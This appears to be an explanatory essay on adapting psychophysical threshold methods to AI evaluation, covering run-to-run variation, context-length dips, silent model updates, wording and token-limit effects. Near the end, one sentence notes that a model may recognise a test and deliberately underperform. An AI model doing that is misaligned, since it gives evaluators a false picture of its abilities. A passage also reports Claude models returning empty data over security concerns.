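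Stretching part of the rating scale doesn't change the predictions, because a decision tree uses only whether a rating is above or below some cut-off. It can change the ability scores, since they come from a curve fitted to the numbers. Item response theory has the same problem, because its units are equal only if success follows a logistic curve. With a different curve, the same answers would produce different spacing.

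A more obvious worry is that the rater is itself a language model. GPT-4o might rate questions as hard because they are hard for it, and it was also the most predictable of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues tested this by repeating the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable. DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with the human consensus at 0.83, almost as well as GPT-4o's, and predicted answers about equally well. Ratings from a much smaller Llama model were somewhat worse on both counts. The results therefore don't depend on one particular rater, though language models learn from similar text and could share the same mistakes.

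Correlations between abilities are harder to deal with. Questions that demand a lot of abstract thinking usually demand a lot of logic too, and some pairs of scales correlate above 0.8. A question that needs level 4 on both appears at level 4 on both curves, so a model that fails it for lack of logic also loses credit for abstraction. Zhou and colleagues reply that a correlation in existing benchmarks doesn't make two abilities the same, and that better-designed questions could separate them. They acknowledge that, until then, the curves depend on which demands occur together in their collection. Six of the 19 ratings predict answers on new benchmarks almost as well as all 19, at 0.74, so the current questions don't give strong evidence for 18 distinct abilities.

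On questions where spatial reasoning was the highest demand, or tied for the highest, models did not do worse as that demand rose. This may be entirely because the collection has few such questions, but a 50% point read from the resulting curve still isn't a usable threshold.

Factors inferred from many models' scores have a different weakness. They may mostly reflect the models' size. Larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a method for finding what makes scores rise together is likely to find size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that this happens both with the factor models psychologists use and with a method computer scientists developed to predict benchmark scores. The number of factors can also depend on the sample. Of two studies done only months apart on different sets of models, one found three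 underlying abilities and the other found one.

ADeLe is less exposed to this problem because it estimates each model's abilities from that model's answers alone. If its knowledge scores rise with model size, the method didn't build that in. For inferred factors, Kearns proposes adding size to the statistical model, so that size helps predict a set of capabilities and those capabilities predict benchmark scores, with an allowance for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, this removed the dominant factor that had tracked size and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the computer scientists' method did.

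## Which assumptions of psychophysics fail for AI models?

Methods for measuring human thresholds make several assumptions, including that two probes at the same level are equally hard. Of these assumptions, that one fails most clearly for AI models. The others often hold in part, and testers can repair several of them.

### Interchangeable probes

Suppose two agents, Models E and F, each attempt ten two-hour tasks six times and succeed in 30 of 60 runs. Model E succeeds in three of the six runs on every task. Model F succeeds in every run on five of the tasks and in no run on the other five.

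Only Model E resembles a person near threshold, who gives varying answers to the same faint tone. Model F gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, so its 50% is the share of tasks it can do. The difference matters to a user who can check the work and try again. With up to three independent attempts per task, Model E would succeed on 87.5% of the tasks, while Model F would still succeed on 50%.

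Real agents are consistent on some tasks and vary from run to run on others. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and varies on the rest. If each run were a coin flip, six runs on the same task would all agree only about 3% of the time.

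Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two sources of variation separately. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs of each problem under each of two prompts. If a test has N problems and R runs per problem, the variance of the average score is

(1/N) × (B + W/R).

B is the variance of the success probability p across tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures run-to-run chance. More runs per task shrink only the W term. Model E has B = 0 and W = 0.25, while Model F has B = 0.25 and W = 0. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks where it varies, B is about 0.167 and W about 0.083. Unlimited runs per task would then make the confidence interval only 18% narrower than it is with one run per task.

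That figure was 14% for the median model in the study and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Treating a model's 495 runs under one prompt as independent would make the interval for predicting success on new problems about half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals, the data could not distinguish between the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking.

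The study used a setting that allows little randomness, and few of its problems were moderately difficult for a given model, so chance would matter more under other conditions. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of particle-physics software tasks, 82.5% of model-task pairs kept the same result over five runs. But in *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once and only 14 every time, so chance played a large part on most of the tasks it could solve.

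The simplest fix is to add different probes at each level before adding runs. Two or three runs per probe are still useful, because a single run can't separate variation between probes from variation between runs. A statistical model can also represent both. In one model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data, each task has its own difficulty, part of which it shares with related tasks. Each agent's success probability on a task can also differ from the predicted value, but it stays the same in every run.

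### A curve that never recovers

A threshold has a clear meaning only if performance doesn't recover beyond it. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, found two models whose performance did recover. They asked five open models whether claims were true and supplied the relevant evidence, surrounded by text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They tested four input lengths, from 2K to 16K tokens, and placed the evidence at 11 evenly spaced positions in each.

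Accuracy generally fell as the input grew. But two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, did worst at 4K tokens and partly recovered at 8K. The dip could be very large when the evidence was in the middle of the text. On one set of claims, with the evidence 40% of the way through, the 8B model scored 70% at 16K tokens but 55% at 4K, which is less than the 61% it scored with no evidence.

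The dip depended strongly on where the evidence appeared. When it came first, the same model scored 79 to 80% at every length. All five models generally did better with the evidence near the beginning or end than in the middle.

Every claim had the same filler text, so something in it could have caused the dip, and testing more claims wouldn't average that out. But the other three models' average scores didn't dip at 4K, so the filler alone can't explain the dip.

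A staircase might never get past the failures at 4K, and fitting a smooth falling curve would hide the dip. A tester should measure a fixed grid of lengths and report every point where performance crosses the criterion. Someone who needs a safe limit should use the first crossing, since a recovery at 16K doesn't help with a 4K document. The tester should also control for position or vary it as a second condition.

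### Independent trials

A person's earlier answers can affect later ones, but a language model that receives each probe in a separate call has no memory of the others, so their order has no effect. Order can matter if the tester puts several probes in one conversation or lets an agent keep notes.

Repeated runs of one item can produce the same wrong answer, because they share whatever makes that item misleading. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the 8B model to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks).

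Testers often treat agreement among runs as a sign that an answer is right. These results weaken that inference, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and majority voting still helped on the mathematics problems, where it removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both modes.

#### What fixed decoding removes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

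Suppose a model answers each of ten questions with a single token. It gives the right answer a probability of 51% on five questions and 49% on the other five, and the remaining probability goes to one wrong answer. If the software samples from these probabilities, the model behaves like Model E and is right about half the time on every question. At temperature zero it behaves like Model F, always right on five questions and always wrong on the other five. Temperature zero removes chance variation between runs, but it can make a tiny difference between questions look like a clean split. A tester who wants to know how a product will behave should use the product's own decoding setting.

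Temperature zero doesn't remove all the variation either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two agent benchmarks. They set the temperature to zero except on reasoning models, which don't offer the setting. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task.

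### A stable subject

A person's threshold can drift with practice or fatigue, but a model's weights stay the same during a test unless someone changes them. The company that hosts the model may change them without notice.

#### Model updates

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token in reply and compared the probabilities of the most likely tokens over time. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. At that average rate, a model would have about a 13% chance of changing during a two-month test.

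The rate varied widely among providers. OpenAI's 19 endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model) showed no changes, while 34 of the 37 changes affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a specific change, and the method can't show whether a change affected accuracy.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can attach that name to a newer version, so testers should use a dated version when one is available.

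A model may change even when its dated name stays the same. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), an effect measured with a dated version of GPT-4o averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The researchers attribute the change to an unannounced update, but eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the testing software.

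Smaller differences need to be compared with a model's ordinary variation. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suggest a silent change in infrastructure. But when other researchers asked unchanged versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions twice, the answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence of an update.

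These studies compared answers or token probabilities, not thresholds. To keep changes in the model from distorting a threshold, a tester can download the model's weights, if they are public, or check for changes by repeating a small fixed set of probes at the start and end of the test.

#### Wording

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small and medium-sized open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. Each problem was reworded about 20 times on average, in ways that should not change the answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording, and only 38.2% in every wording. The models ran at temperature zero, so little of this variation should come from random sampling.

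The low figure exaggerates the effect on a typical score. If a model got each wording right 95% of the time, independently, it would get all 20 wordings of a problem right only 36% of the time. Language models also wrote and checked the rewordings, and the researchers didn't measure whether people agreed that each rewording kept the same answer. When the researchers used other models to write and check them, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 46% to between 34 and 36%, but the ranking of models by fragility hardly changed.

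Other studies found smaller effects. In *KairosAgent* (2026), rewording an agent's instructions for using its tools changed accuracy by at most 1.95 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues found that sensitivity to paraphrased instructions varied considerably between models, although most models handled simulated technical faults well.

A small effect can move a threshold a long way if the response curve is shallow. In the earlier invented example, a two-point drop would lower Model A's threshold by about 7% and Model B's by about 30%.

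Repeating one prompt won't reveal how much a model's answers depend on wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that models asked to select genes gave very stable answers when a prompt was repeated, but different answers to two prompts with nearly the same meaning. It is better to fit a separate curve for each of several prompts, as *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* did, and to report the range of thresholds.

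#### Tools and reasoning budget

An agent's performance may also depend on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and runs its loop of actions. METR (2026) compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products for their own models. Neither comparison showed a significant difference. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, almost exactly what chance would give, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5%.

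This is good evidence against a large advantage for the commercial products on METR's tasks, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Tools can still matter, as Belcak and colleagues' results with file searching show.

A limit on reasoning has little effect until the model reaches it. When METR raised Opus 4.5's token budget with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, its time horizon barely changed. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), by contrast, Phi-4-reasoning normally used about 6,100 tokens per answer, and a limit of 1,024 cut its accuracy from 72.2% to 53.5%.

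The same token limit can affect models very differently. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested four companies' models on competition mathematics. With a tenth of the tokens they needed, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved none of the problems, while xAI's Grok solved 83%. Google's Gemini solved 67% with no reasoning and 17% with reasoning that was cut off partway. A threshold therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget, and a tester should report all of them.

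### Constant guess and lapse rates

The psychometric function has one guess rate and one lapse rate for the whole curve. A tester can insist that a person answer in a forced-choice test, but a model may refuse, reply in the wrong format or run out of tokens, and any of these may become more common as the probes get harder.

Refusals lower the guess rate. On a four-choice test, a model that always guesses when it doesn't know gets 25% of the questions it can't answer right. If it refuses 40% of them and guesses on the rest, it gets only 15%. Models also differ in when they refuse. In *Test Before You Deploy*, three Claude models returned empty data on one task because of security concerns, while the older Claude Haiku 3.5 supplied the data.

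A correct answer with a formatting error can look like a lapse. METR rescored some runs after finding that its scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. In *ARIA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested the software of a car's entertainment system, running each of six scenarios five times. Most of the variation between runs came from runs that ended in an error. The runs that reached a verdict on the same scenario agreed.

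Truncation can be a much bigger problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a reasoning model normally gives its answer last, so it scores zero if it runs out of tokens first. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 93% of a small Qwen model's answers. Its accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 62.4% with a limit of about 8,000.

As with longer inputs, the lapse rate can rise with probe difficulty, because harder probes can lead to longer reasoning. Suppose a model gets 90% of its finished answers right at every level, but runs out of tokens on 2% of the easy probes and 40% of the hard ones. Its score falls from 88% to 54%, which looks like a threshold in ability. *Medmarks* (2026) found that models typically wrote more on medical questions they got wrong. One model reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens on 13% of questions, and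 several others on 1 to 3%.

A tester can check for this by raising the token limit until the scores stop changing. In one of Verma's experiments, raising it from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made none wrong. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens corrected none of 1,319 answers and made one wrong. The higher limit increased average use by only 2.9 tokens.

Refusals and format errors also need separate counts at each level, because a single lapse rate won't describe them if their rates change along the axis. Even a constant rate should be estimated from the model's own data. When METR tried capping success at 99.5%, it relied on human research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, and it said it hadn't considered the choice carefully.

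Psychophysicists also assume that the subject cooperates, but a model may recognise a test and deliberately perform below its ability.

### Where models are easier subjects

Models have some advantages over people as subjects, since they don't get tired and can answer the same item repeatedly without remembering it. Someone who has read a contract will remember it, so the tester can't fairly ask them the same question about a longer version. A model can answer that question at all six lengths, 20 times each, in separate calls. This gives a response curve for a single item and shows directly whether the model behaves more like Model E or Model F.

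The tester can repeat the whole experiment with one thing changed, as Althoubi did by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. This is harder with hosted models. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that most providers don't let users fix the random choices or don't guarantee the same results after a change of infrastructure. Althoubi also describes a researcher who tried to switch off a hosted model's reasoning, but the provider accepted the setting and ignored it. A tester should confirm that a setting changes the output before relying on it.

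Some models also report the probability of each possible answer. If a model gives the right option a probability of 70%, the tester can read that figure from one call, whereas 100 randomly sampled answers would estimate it only to within about 5 percentage points. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) used a related measure in a test where Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, compared the populations of two places. The gap between the model's internal scores for the two answers tended to grow with the ratio of the populations. A tester could use this gap to detect that a model is becoming less certain before its answers start to change.

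Many hosted models don't return token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them. The values also varied between identical requests, so the tester may need to average several.

Answer probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons first, because they depend on the reasoning it has just written. If that reasoning leads to a wrong answer, the model may still give the answer a very high probability. Althoubi found that a high answer probability from the 8B Qwen3 model was associated with a correct answer when reasoning was off and with an error when it was on. A tester should check how the probabilities relate to accuracy in each mode before using them in place of repeated answers.
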